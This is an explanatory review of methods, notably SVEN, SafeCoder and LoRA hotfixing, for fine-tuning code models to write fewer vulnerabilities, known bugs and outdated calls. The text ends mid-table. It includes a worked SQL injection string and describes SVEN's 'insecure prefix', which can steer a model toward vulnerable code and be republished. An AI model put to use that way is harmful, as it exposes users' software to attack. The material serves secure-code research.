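# Fine-tuning code language models to suppress unwanted behaviour: methods, evidence and limits

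## What code models do wrong and how fine-tuning changes them

A code model is a large language model used to write or complete code. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, was an early one, and programmers now let tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI write and change code for them. These models also produce unwanted code, including programs with security holes, old bugs, calls to functions that a library has retired, someone's password, or a function copied without its licence. Some will help a user write malware. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is one way to make such output rarer. The forms of fine-tuning that need less computation train less than 1% of the model's weights.

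### How a code model writes a program

A code model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket, a run of spaces. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole program y after a prompt x is the product of these steps:

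p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training on public code adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token in each file more probable. This objective does not measure whether the code is safe or works.

A small example shows why this matters. The following Python function looks up users by e-mail address:

```python
def find_users(db, email):
    cur = db.cursor()
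    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

The function builds its database query by joining strings, so whatever a visitor types becomes part of the command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into `email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, and gets the whole table back. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software weakness. The repair changes one line:

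```python
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

Here `%s` is a placeholder. The program passes the address separately, and the database library makes sure the database treats it as a value, never as part of the command.

Both versions return the same rows for an ordinary address, so both pass an ordinary test. Their code is also identical up to the space after `email =`, where one continues with a quotation mark and the other with a percent sign. The probabilities the model assigns to those two continuations largely decide whether the program is safe. If the training files contain many queries built by joining strings, the model will often produce the quotation mark.

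*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of how often code models write vulnerable code. Its results are now mostly of historical interest, but its design still influences the field. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a particular weakness, and asked the summer 2021 version of Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. They checked the results with an automatic code scanner or by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. On the three SQL injection tasks, 8 of 12, 12 of 25 and 13 of 20 programs were vulnerable. The tasks were chosen because they could lead to vulnerable code, so the 40% figure does not estimate the rate in everyday code. The study also did not check whether the programs worked.

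Pearce and colleagues then took one SQL task and varied the text around it. The unchanged prompt gave 6 vulnerable programs out of 25. Asking for the task to be done "in a secure manner" gave 10 of 25, and adding a comment about a previously fixed SQL injection vulnerability gave 12. These samples are too small to conclude much from the differences. Two other variations had a clearer effect. None of 18 completions were vulnerable when the file already contained a different, secure database function, compared with 17 of 18 when that function was insecure. Copilot followed the pattern of the code above the cursor, as one would expect from a system that produces likely text.

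### What is in the training data

The Stack v2 is a large public collection of source code for training code models. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, matched its 583 million file versions against a database holding the change history of nearly all public projects. About 17% of the file versions had a newer version, and about 17% of those appeared to have received a bug fix, judging by the programmer's message describing the change. Even the smaller, cleaned edition of the collection held 19,944 file versions for which a later version fixed a publicly catalogued vulnerability, covering 6,947 different vulnerabilities. Half of all the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the collection appeared in 2024.

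Similarly, files often lose their licences when programmers copy them between projects. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced about 286,000 files in the cleaned edition to projects with restrictive licences, although the collection listed those files as permissively licensed or as having no licence.

Outdated code gets into training data because old code stays online. PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021, and public repositories contain files that use each of the three names. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for 145 such replacements in eight Python libraries and collected 9,022 functions that still made the old call and 19,103 that made the new one. If a model was trained before a replacement, its training data contains only the old name. *Correct Code,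 Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) ranks the recency of the training data first among the causes of outdated suggestions.

Jahanshahi and Mockus assumed, without testing, that the bad files cause the bad output. The assumption is reasonable, and the Copilot results fit it. But a model can also write a bug that was not in its training data, and cleaner data would not prevent that.

### How often it happens

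Insecure code is the best-measured of these behaviours. Current models produce it less often than models did in 2021, but the rate is still not low. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 tasks in five programming languages, with 100 attempts per task. They ran each program against ordinary tests and against an attack. For each company's newest flagship model, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of attempts produced code that worked but was vulnerable to the attack. Newer models were safer than older ones in every family, but a few weaknesses barely changed. For example, almost every model, old or new, wrote code that let an attacker forge log entries.

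Other studies give much higher figures, mainly because they measure different things. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found 55.8% of the outputs vulnerable on average, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, cites a benchmark of complete web applications in which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. *SecureForge* (2026) told frontier models to write secure code and gave them the scanner's guidelines, but more than 13% of the output was still vulnerable. The limited effect of such prompting is part of the case for changing the model itself.

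Code models can reproduce known bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code above a documented bug in Java files and compared the line each model wrote next with the original buggy line and its fix. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original one; for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. Earlier, in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that Codex, the model behind the first Copilot, produced known one-statement bugs up to twice as often as the known correct code. An identical line does not prove that the model memorised the file, since the mistake may just be an easy one to make at that point in the code.

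**Outdated functions.** *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that 37.4% of the library functions GPT-3.5 predicted were ones the library's developers had retired. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the rate depends heavily on which libraries a study picks.

**Licensed code.** In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) set a threshold for "striking similarity" to tell copying from coincidence. They based it on the difference between WizardCoder's completions of 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. They then had 14 models complete 4,187 published Python functions from their openings. The three models that were best at programming crossed the threshold in 0.88% (DeepSeek-Coder-V2), 1.12% (GPT-4o) and 2.01% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of cases. When the original carried a copyleft licence, which requires derived software to use the same licence, only Claude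 3.5 Sonnet ever named the licence correctly.

*CodeIPPrompt*, an earlier test of the same problem, attributes it to the large share of restrictively licensed code in the training data. StarCoder2, whose developers filtered out copyleft files one by one, reproduced no copyleft code in LiCoEval. But it produced only 13 strikingly similar outputs in total, and several unfiltered models also scored zero on copyleft code.

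**Private data.** Programmers leave real addresses and credentials in public files. In *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) reviewed 146 studies. They concluded that code models can leak e-mail addresses, passwords and IP addresses, and that it was unclear how well existing countermeasures worked.

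Models also invent software packages and recommend them to users, and they comply with requests for malicious programs. In the malicious programs, the problem is what the user asked for, and the code itself may be excellent.

### Ways to change the model

Full fine-tuning carries on the original training with new examples. It adjusts every weight, written together as θ, to lower the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

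on the chosen programs y. Train a model on the repaired database function and the probability of the percent sign at the fork goes up. Probabilities sum to one, so the quotation mark becomes less likely without anyone having to show the model a bad example.

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory because the computer has to hold the weights, a gradient for each weight and, with the usual optimiser, two running averages for each weight. Parameter-efficient methods avoid most of the extra memory use by training a small set of parameters, usually added ones, and leaving the rest of the model fixed. *A Systematic Literature Review of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Code Models* (Haque, Afrin and Mastropaolo, 2025) describes a family of such methods, and five of them are common in work on code models.

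**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. An input x to that part of the model now produces

h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a fixed scaling number. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. Training starts with B at zero, so the model begins exactly where the base model was. Suppose W₀ is 4096 by 4096. It holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4096 each, 131,072 together, or 0.78% of the original. The price is that the update can respond to only 16 independent directions in the input. Once training ends, a developer can add the product to W₀ and discard A and B, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

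**QLoRA** trains the same two matrices but stores W₀ at lower precision:

h = dequantise(W₀ᵠ)x + (α/r) · BAx

where W₀ᵠ is the rounded copy, typically with 4 bits per weight. The matrix above takes about 33.6 megabytes at 16 bits per weight and 8.4 megabytes at 4 bits, plus a little for the scaling factors that turn the rounded numbers back into ordinary ones. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Techniques for Code Generation with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, with LoRA in under 19 gigabytes of graphics memory. With QLoRA they fitted the 34-billion version into 24 gigabytes, the size of a single consumer card. The rounding alters the base model slightly before any training happens, so a fair comparison uses the rounded base model as its starting point.

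**Prompt tuning** leaves all the weights alone. A model turns each input token into a vector, and prompt tuning places m trained vectors in front of them:

(p₁, …, pₘ, x₁, …, xₙ)

They work like an instruction at the start of the prompt, but they don't have to correspond to words. Training finds them by lowering the same loss L.

**Prefix tuning** does this at every layer. In the attention step, the model compares a query vector q with a key for each earlier token and takes a weighted average of the matching values. Prefix tuning puts trained rows Pᴷ and Pⱽ above the keys K and values V:

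softmax(q · (Pᴷ; K)ᵀ / √d) · (Pⱽ; V)

where d is the length of a key vector and the semicolon means "stacked on". Every later token can then draw on the trained rows, in each layer separately.

**(IA)³** adds no rows and no matrices. It stretches or shrinks numbers that the model already computes, using three trained vectors per layer:

softmax(q · (lᴷ ⊙ K)ᵀ / √d) · (lⱽ ⊙ V) in the attention step, and W₂(lᶠ ⊙ g(W₁x)) in the feed-forward step

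where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, W₁ and W₂ are the fixed feed-forward matrices and g is the function between them. All three vectors start as ones, which changes nothing.

The methods differ a great deal in size. These are the counts for a model with the dimensions of CodeLlama-7B, which has 32 layers, vectors of length 4096 and a feed-forward width of 11,008:

| Method | Setting | Parameters trained |
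|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | about 6.7 billion |
| LoRA or QLoRA | rank 16, two attention matrices per layer | 8,388,608 |
| Prefix tuning | 20 positions | 5,242,880 |
| (IA)³ | three vectors per layer | 614,400 |
| Prompt tuning | 20 positions | 81,920 |

Training a small number of parameters can still have a large effect on behaviour, because even twenty vectors at the front of the input can influence every token that follows. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which is why Weyssow and colleagues left out closed models such as Codex, and why most published experiments use open models of 16 billion parameters or fewer.

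### Measuring the change

The easiest way to check code for security is with a static analyser, a program that looks for weaknesses in code without running it. CodeQL, which Pearce and colleagues used, is the best-known in this field; the set of Python rules they ran covers 153 properties. The security rate is the share of generated programs in which the chosen checker finds no weakness. The rate depends on the checker, which can miss weaknesses, and a program that does nothing counts as secure.

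So studies also need to know whether the code works. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests of a task. Researchers generate n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over tasks. If 30 of 100 programs pass, pass@1 is 30% but pass@10 is about 98%, so a score means little without its k. Replace c with the number of programs that both pass the tests and withstand the attack, and the same formula gives a joint measure. At k = 1 that is the joint rate, the share of programs that are both secure and working. The results of Santos de Moura and colleagues show why it helps to have both numbers. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were secure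 as well rose by about as much. The share that worked but were insecure hardly changed.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the target, and some studies guard against this with a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler). It adds a cost to the loss whenever the new model's next-token probabilities depart from the base model's:

loss = L + β · Σᵥ p_new(v) · log( p_new(v) / p_base(v) )

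The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that at the fork in the database function, the base model gives the quotation mark a probability of 60% and the percent sign 40%, and fine-tuning changes these to 5% and 95%. The sum there is about 0.70, whereas it is zero wherever the two models agree. Applying the penalty to ordinary code therefore keeps the model's other behaviour close to the base model's, but applying it at the fork works against the repair.

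That 5% also illustrates the difference between suppression, which makes an output rarer, and removal, which leaves nothing in the model from which anyone could recover it. The fine-tuned model still writes the joined query one time in twenty, and might write it far more often below an insecure function like the one Pearce and colleagues planted. If the fine-tuning is an unmerged LoRA update, recovery is trivial, because switching the update off restores the base model. After merging, recovery takes more effort, perhaps a different prompt or a little further training. Removal is also much harder to establish, because a new attempt could still recover the behaviour after many others have failed, and one success is enough to show that it was still there.

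Whether a developer needs to suppress a behaviour or remove the model's ability to produce it depends on the behaviour. For SQL injection, reliable suppression is enough, because joining strings is a normal part of Python and a model that could no longer do it would be useless. A password that the model could leak needs to be removed, because one successful extraction is enough to do the harm.

A higher security score after fine-tuning is not enough to show that the unwanted behaviour fell, because some measures may count broken programs as secure. Even if the behaviour did fall, the change may not hold when users word their requests differently or when someone trains the model again. Fine-tuning may also change how the model handles the many other tasks people rely on it for besides database queries.

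## Experiments that train on pairs of insecure and repaired code

When a programmer fixes a security hole in a public project, the project's history keeps both versions of the function. The two versions usually do the same job, and the few tokens that differ are the ones that made the first version unsafe. Two methods from ETH Zurich, SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024), use such pairs to fine-tune code models. This early work used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and other researchers have since tested both methods more strictly. A good deal of later work builds on them, including experiments that apply SVEN's loss function to much narrower faults.

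### Choosing the pairs

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, began with three existing collections of security fixes. CrossVul and Big-Vul draw on the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and VUDENC comes from a keyword search of GitHub. All three contain many changes that are useless for training. For example, one programmer only changed a directory name, but VUDENC lists the change as a fix for a vulnerability that lets visitors read files outside a permitted folder, because the commit message contained the words "path" and "fix". Other entries mix a real fix with unrelated tidying, or rely on a command that exists in only one project.

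He and Vechev reviewed the changes by hand and kept 803 pairs, or 1,606 functions, in Python and C or C++. The pairs cover nine CWEs, all on a widely used list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. SQL injection accounts for 408 of the functions and reading past the end of an array for 290.

SVEN's labels seem to be accurate. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, manually checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable from several such datasets and agreed with 94% of SVEN's labels. Earlier manual checks had found only 25% of the labels correct in Big-Vul and 47.8% in CrossVul.

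He and Vechev also tested whether the manual work was worth it. They used the same method to train a model on all 15,207 pairs from the three collections, about 19 times as many. The resulting model was worse at writing secure code and at writing working code.

### Two prefixes and a mask

SVEN uses prefix tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* for tasks such as turning tables into sentences. In SVEN, He and Vechev leave the code model's weights unchanged and train two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for insecure code. A developer who wants safer output uses only the secure prefix. For CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model, each prefix has eight positions and is 0.094% of the model's size, and training took about an hour.

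During training, the insecure prefix serves as a contrast to the secure prefix. After training, it also shows how much less secure someone could make the model's code, for example by attaching the prefix to an open model and republishing the result.

Training also requires a list of which tokens matter, called a mask. A program creates it by comparing the two versions of each function and assigning a 1 to every token in changed code and a 0 to every other token. In the repaired database function from the previous section, the mask marks little more than the `%s` and the new punctuation around `email`.

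SVEN marks the whole changed line in the insecure version because many repairs only add code. If a programmer fixes a vulnerability by wrapping a visitor's input in a cleaning function, the repair doesn't delete or alter any characters in the old version, so a character-by-character mask would leave no code to train the insecure prefix on.

### The three losses on the database function

Write c for the label of a training program, secure or insecure, and ¬c for the opposite label. Then p(xₜ | c) is the probability of token xₜ when the prefix for c is attached, given all the tokens before it. The first loss is ordinary language modelling, restricted to the changed tokens by the mask m:

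L_LM = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | c)

The second loss contrasts the two prefixes, again only on changed tokens:

L_CT = −Σₜ mₜ · log [ p(xₜ | c) / ( p(xₜ | c) + p(xₜ | ¬c) ) ]

The third is a KL penalty on the unchanged tokens:

L_KL = Σₜ (1 − mₜ) · KL( p(· | c) ‖ p_base )

The total is L_LM + 4·L_CT + 1.6·L_KL, with the weights that He and Vechev chose for CodeGen-2.7B.

Suppose that partway through training the model gives the following invented probabilities. The first two rows are for the token after `email =`, where the safe and unsafe versions differ. The last two are for the token after `return cur.`, which is the same in both.

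| Next token | Base model | Secure prefix | Insecure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| percent sign (safe) | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| quotation mark (unsafe) | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| `fetchall` | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| `fetchone` | 10% | 20% | 10% |

In the repaired program, the correct token where the two programs diverge is the percent sign. The language modelling loss is −log 0.70, or about 0.36, and it falls as the secure prefix makes the percent sign more likely. The contrastive loss is −log(0.70 / 0.90), or about 0.25, and it falls if the secure prefix makes the percent sign more likely or the insecure prefix makes it less likely.

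On the insecure program, the two prefixes swap roles. The language modelling loss is −log 0.80, about 0.22, and it trains the insecure prefix to write the quotation mark. The contrastive loss is −log(0.80 / 1.10), about 0.32. Training lowers it partly by making the quotation mark less likely under the secure prefix, so the secure prefix learns from bad examples as well as good ones.

The contrastive loss would not be enough without the first loss, because it depends only on the ratio of the probabilities under the two prefixes. If the percent sign had a probability of 7% with the secure prefix and 2% with the other, instead of 70% and 20%, the contrastive loss would still be 0.25, but the model would rarely write the safe query with the secure prefix.

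After `return cur.` in the secure version, the fine-tuned model's probability for `fetchall` has drifted needlessly from the base model's 90% to 80%. The KL penalty there is 0.8 · log(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.1), or about 0.04, and it pulls the probability back towards 90%. The penalty is switched off at the fork, where the secure and insecure versions diverge, so it does not directly oppose the repair.

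### What SVEN changed

He and Vechev tested the prefixes on 18 unfinished programs covering the nine CWEs, most of them adapted from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues. The model completed each program 25 times. The researchers dropped duplicates and anything that would not compile or parse, checked the rest with CodeQL, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

CodeGen-2.7B had a security rate of 59.1% without a prefix, 92.3% with the secure prefix and 36.8% with the insecure prefix. The secure prefix also raised the rates of the 350-million- and 6.1-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen to above 85%. The secure prefix suppresses the old behaviour but does not remove it, because the behaviour returns when the prefix is detached.

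The gains varied by task. For programs that remove an e-mail address from a database, an average of 16.5 out of 25 were secure with the base model, and all were secure with the prefix. For C programs that allocate memory and must check whether the allocation worked, none were secure with the base model, and just under half were with the prefix. The security rate fell by 11.3 percentage points on one task, which involved using memory after releasing it.

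To see whether the model could still program, He and Vechev used HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with tests:

| CodeGen model | pass@1 before | pass@1 with secure prefix | pass@100 before | pass@100 with secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 6.7% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 14.0% | 11.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| 6.1 billion | 18.6% | 16.9% | 52.2% | 50.9% |

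These losses are minor at pass@100, but a user who takes the first suggestion from the 2.7-billion-parameter model gets about a sixth fewer working programs. He and Vechev nonetheless regard the losses as minor.

Further experiments on CodeGen-2.7B tested which parts of the method matter. Replacing the prefixes with a comment such as "The following code is secure" gave no control over security. Fine-tuning the whole model with those comments also gave no control and destroyed the model's ability to write working programs. Training on every token instead of the changed ones gave the weakest security control of the four masks tested, and the mixed mask gave the strongest.

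Setting the loss weights involves a trade-off between security and working code. Raising the contrastive weight above 4 damaged working code, while raising the KL weight above 1.6 protected it but reduced the gain in security.

To test SVEN on new wording, He and Vechev adapted the rewordings of one SQL task that Pearce and colleagues had tried on Copilot. With the secure prefix, the security rate was 100% on every rewording, even with an insecure database function earlier in the file. This is encouraging, but SQL injection is the weakness with the most training examples. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) later found that adversarial changes to the prompt lower the security of both SVEN and SafeCoder.

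On CWEs absent from the training data, the security rate of CodeGen-2.7B rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on 12 tasks covering four CWEs, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on 17 tasks covering 13 others. One success was on a task that reads YAML data, where Python programmers should call `safe_load` instead of `load`. The training set contained no call to `safe_load` but did contain other functions whose names begin with `safe_`, and He and Vechev think this is probably why the prefix helped. If so, some of the transfer depends on helpful naming, and there is no reason to expect it where the safe function has an unrelated name.

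### SafeCoder: collecting repairs automatically

SVEN's data took a lot of manual work and covered only two groups of languages. SVEN was also designed for models that complete code, while most people now use instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned on requests paired with good answers. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) addressed these limits with SafeCoder.

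They started from 145 million changes to public GitHub projects and narrowed them down in stages:

1. A cheap filter looked for security keywords in the programmer's message and rejected changes that touched more than 40 lines or two files. About 150,000 changes remained.
2. CodeQL analysed the project before and after each change. This worked for only about 25,000 of them, typically because the others needed libraries that the researchers' system could not find.
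3. A change counted as a repair if CodeQL found a given type of weakness before it and none afterwards. That left 1,211 examples.
4. Two CWEs dominated the set, so the researchers thinned those out and cleaned the rest, which left 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs and six languages.

GPT-4 then wrote a short instruction for each pair, describing what both versions do without mentioning security. The model is therefore trained to write the secure version even when the instruction doesn't ask for it. With SVEN's 803 pairs added, the full set has 1,268 pairs and covers 25 CWEs.

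Some combinations of language and CWE have very few examples in this set. SQL injection in Go, for instance, has only eight. He and colleagues therefore repeated examples at random until each combination had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. In tests on StarCoder-1B, this raised the average security rate and made it vary less between training runs.

### Lowering the probability of insecure tokens

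SafeCoder trains one model and has no insecure prefix, so it cannot use SVEN's contrastive loss. It keeps the mask and the language modelling loss on the changed tokens of the secure version. For the insecure version it uses an unlikelihood loss:

L_vul = −Σₜ mₜ · log(1 − p(xₜ))

Here xₜ is a token of the insecure program. The loss is close to zero when the model gives that token almost no probability, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this loss to stop language models from repeating themselves.

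Suppose, with new invented numbers for the database function, that the model assigns a probability of 60% to the quotation mark, 30% to the percent sign and 10% to all other tokens together. The unlikelihood loss on the quotation mark is −log 0.40, about 0.92. If training lowers that probability to 5%, the loss falls to −log 0.95, about 0.05.

But this loss does not determine which tokens gain the other 55 points, and all of them could go to tokens that make the query invalid. Training therefore also needs the language modelling loss on the percent sign, which is −log 0.30, or about 1.20, and stays high until the safe version becomes more likely.

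### Why SafeCoder mixes in ordinary instructions

SVEN relies on the KL penalty to protect the model's other abilities. The penalty and the security losses act on different tokens, but the same trained parameters produce all the tokens. A penalty strong enough to preserve the model's predictions on unchanged tokens therefore also limits how much the security losses can alter its predictions on the changed ones. He and Vechev saw this trade-off when they varied the KL weight.

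SafeCoder drops the penalty and mixes the security pairs with an ordinary instruction dataset, which had about 33,000 programming examples for code models and 18,000 conversations for general-purpose models. At each step the training program draws an example at random. The model trains on the whole answer if the example is an ordinary request, and with the two masked losses if it is a security pair. The ordinary examples maintain skills the model might otherwise lose, and removing the penalty means that training no longer ties the model to the behaviour of an insecure earlier version.

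He et al. compared SVEN and SafeCoder on StarCoder-1B and Phi-2, using the same security data for both. They applied SVEN after ordinary instruction tuning and tried eight KL weights from 0.2 to 25.6. With SVEN, higher security came with lower HumanEval scores, and no weight gave the best of both, whereas SafeCoder did well on both. Because they replaced SVEN's prefixes with full fine-tuning, the experiment compares the two kinds of loss and does not show how SVEN's original prefixes would have performed on these models.

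### What SafeCoder changed

The main test had 60 tasks, with 100 programs per task, and used CodeQL to check the programs for vulnerabilities. Jingxuan He and colleagues used LoRA for the three models with 7 billion parameters and full fine-tuning for the smaller ones. The fairest comparison is with the same model after ordinary instruction tuning alone, since that already makes the code somewhat more secure.

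| Model | Security rate, base model | After ordinary instruction tuning | With SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, ordinary tuning | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
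| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

SafeCoder added 21 to 30 percentage points. Prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct with the exact weakness to avoid added much less, raising its rate from 63.3% to 71.0%.

Training slightly lowered all six models' HumanEval scores, by between 0.9 and 2.7 points. On MBPP, a second set of programming problems, four models' scores barely changed, while CodeLlama's fell by 2.7 points and Phi-2's rose by 5.6. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by 1.5 points or less.

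He and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Security rate, StarCoder-1B | Security rate, Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Without the masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Without the 465 new pairs | 74.1% | 69.2% |

The new data made the biggest difference, partly because the researchers wrote at least one test task for every combination of CWE and language in those 465 pairs.

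The averages also hide some bad failures. StarCoder-1B with SafeCoder had a security rate of 100% on most tasks, but only 3% on a Python task that hashes a password, compared with 97% after ordinary instruction tuning. On a database query in Go, the rate fell from 81% to 5%, leaving most of the generated programs open to SQL injection. The automatically collected pairs appear to be responsible, because the version trained without them scored 93% and 100% on these two tasks.

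SafeCoder did little for weaknesses outside its training data. On 15 tasks covering ten such CWEs, the rate of secure code went from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B, from 49.3% to 50.4% for CodeLlama-7B and from 63.3% to 62.8% for Phi-2. Only Mistral 7B improved noticeably, from 57.7% to 67.4%. SafeCoder's result looks weaker than SVEN's, but its test was also harder. The test left out several weaknesses that SVEN had handled well without training on them, including the YAML one, because SafeCoder's training data covered them. Together, the two papers suggest that a developer should expect improvement mainly on weaknesses covered by the training pairs.

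### What a security rate under CodeQL can show

The experiments show that a small amount of well-chosen training changes what these models write. The effect is large and appears in nine models from several families, and SVEN's insecure prefix makes the same model's code less secure. But the experiments measured the effect on chosen tasks, each aimed at one weakness, and used CodeQL to check only for that weakness. A program that avoided SQL injection but contained a different vulnerability could therefore count as secure.

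An additional problem with SafeCoder is that CodeQL both selected the new training pairs and graded the results. The researchers also adapted many of the test tasks from examples in CodeQL's repository. If CodeQL wrongly accepts some kind of repair, the model can learn that repair and have it graded as secure. SVEN is less exposed to this problem because people chose its training pairs.

The security rate also does not measure the chance that a user will get secure code. SVEN's version excludes duplicates, and a confident model often writes the same program many times. On one array task, about 20 of the 25 completions with the secure prefix were duplicates, so the reported rate was calculated from four or five programs.

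The most serious gap is that neither paper tested whether code that passed CodeQL's security checks also worked. Both measured security on tasks without tests, and measured whether code worked on general programming problems unrelated to security. A model could therefore raise its security rate by writing database code that does not work, and its HumanEval score would not show this. This does happen. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) added tests to tasks of this kind and found that CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN had a security rate of 71.91% but wrote code that was both secure and correct only 29.14% of the time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that when SVEN or SafeCoder broke a program that had worked before, it was usually because the model had left code out.

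## Experiments on narrow faults: known bugs, leaked e-mail addresses and invented packages

SVEN and SafeCoder target whole classes of weakness, and their results depend on what CodeQL recognises. Other faults are easier to check for. A program can compare a generated line with a known bug, search the output for e-mail addresses, or look up a package name in a registry. Researchers have fine-tuned models against all three faults and reported large reductions. But a model can also avoid these faults by writing nothing useful, as happened in some of these experiments.

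### Hotfixing known bugs

In ordinary software, a hotfix is a quick repair that hides a critical symptom without breaking the system. Yang and Lo (2024) applied the idea to code models in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*. They define a hotfix as a small, temporary change that is quick to obtain and aimed at one issue. Correcting the training data and retraining the model would be a complete repair, but this takes weeks, and the training data for many models is not public.

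Yang and Lo used the one-statement Java bugs that Jesse and colleagues had collected: 16,899 examples, each with the code above the bug, the buggy statement and the programmer's fix. One example comes from ACRA, a library that reports crashes in Android apps. The code extracts the first line of an error report and then looks for a colon, but the buggy version searches the whole report:

```java
final int index2 = stacktrace.indexOf(':');   // bug
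final int index2 = firstLine.indexOf(':');    // fix
```

Yang and Lo trained on 80% of the examples and tested the hotfix on a separate 10%, so the test bugs were not in the training data. They used two versions of CodeGen, with 350 million and 2 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten continuations per test prompt, and a program compared the first line of each with the buggy statement and the fix.

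On the 2-billion-parameter model, LoRA cut exact repeats of the bugs from 3,393 to 1,753 and raised exact fixes from 2,555 to 5,196. Prompting the unmodified model with a comment that describes the fix had much less effect, with 3,027 repeats and 2,718 fixes, and it only works if someone already knows the fix. The LoRA matrices take up 13.9 megabytes, compared with 5.69 gigabytes for the model.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, a reduction in buggy code of up to 50.47%. That result comes from 4-bit QLoRA, which left 1,681 repeats. LoRA reduced buggy code by 48.35%.

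These counts leave out most of the test's roughly 16,900 outputs. About 65% matched neither the bug nor the fix before the hotfix, compared with about 59% afterwards. An unmatched output could be correct code written differently, the same bug written differently, or a new bug. Yang and Lo compared text and did not run the programs, so the experiment shows that the model repeats known bugs less often but does not measure how many bugs it writes overall.

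### Four losses compared

Yang and Lo also tested which training loss works best. Write F for the average of −log p over the tokens that the fix added, and B for the same average over the buggy tokens that it removed. The four losses are:

- **Vanilla:** the ordinary loss on every token of the fixed example.
- **Guided:** F alone, so only the added tokens count.
- **Unlearn:** −B, which training lowers by making the buggy tokens less likely.
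- **Dual:** (F + F/(F + B))/2, which adapts SVEN's contrast between two prefixes to a single set of trained parameters.

Suppose the model gives `firstLine` a probability of 30% and `stacktrace` 60%. Then F is 1.20, B is 0.51, and the Dual loss is (1.20 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.95. If training changes the probabilities to 80% and 10%, F falls to 0.22, B rises to 2.30, and the Dual loss falls to about 0.16.

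These are the results for LoRA on the 2-billion-parameter model:

| Loss | Repeated bugs | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3,393 | 2,555 |
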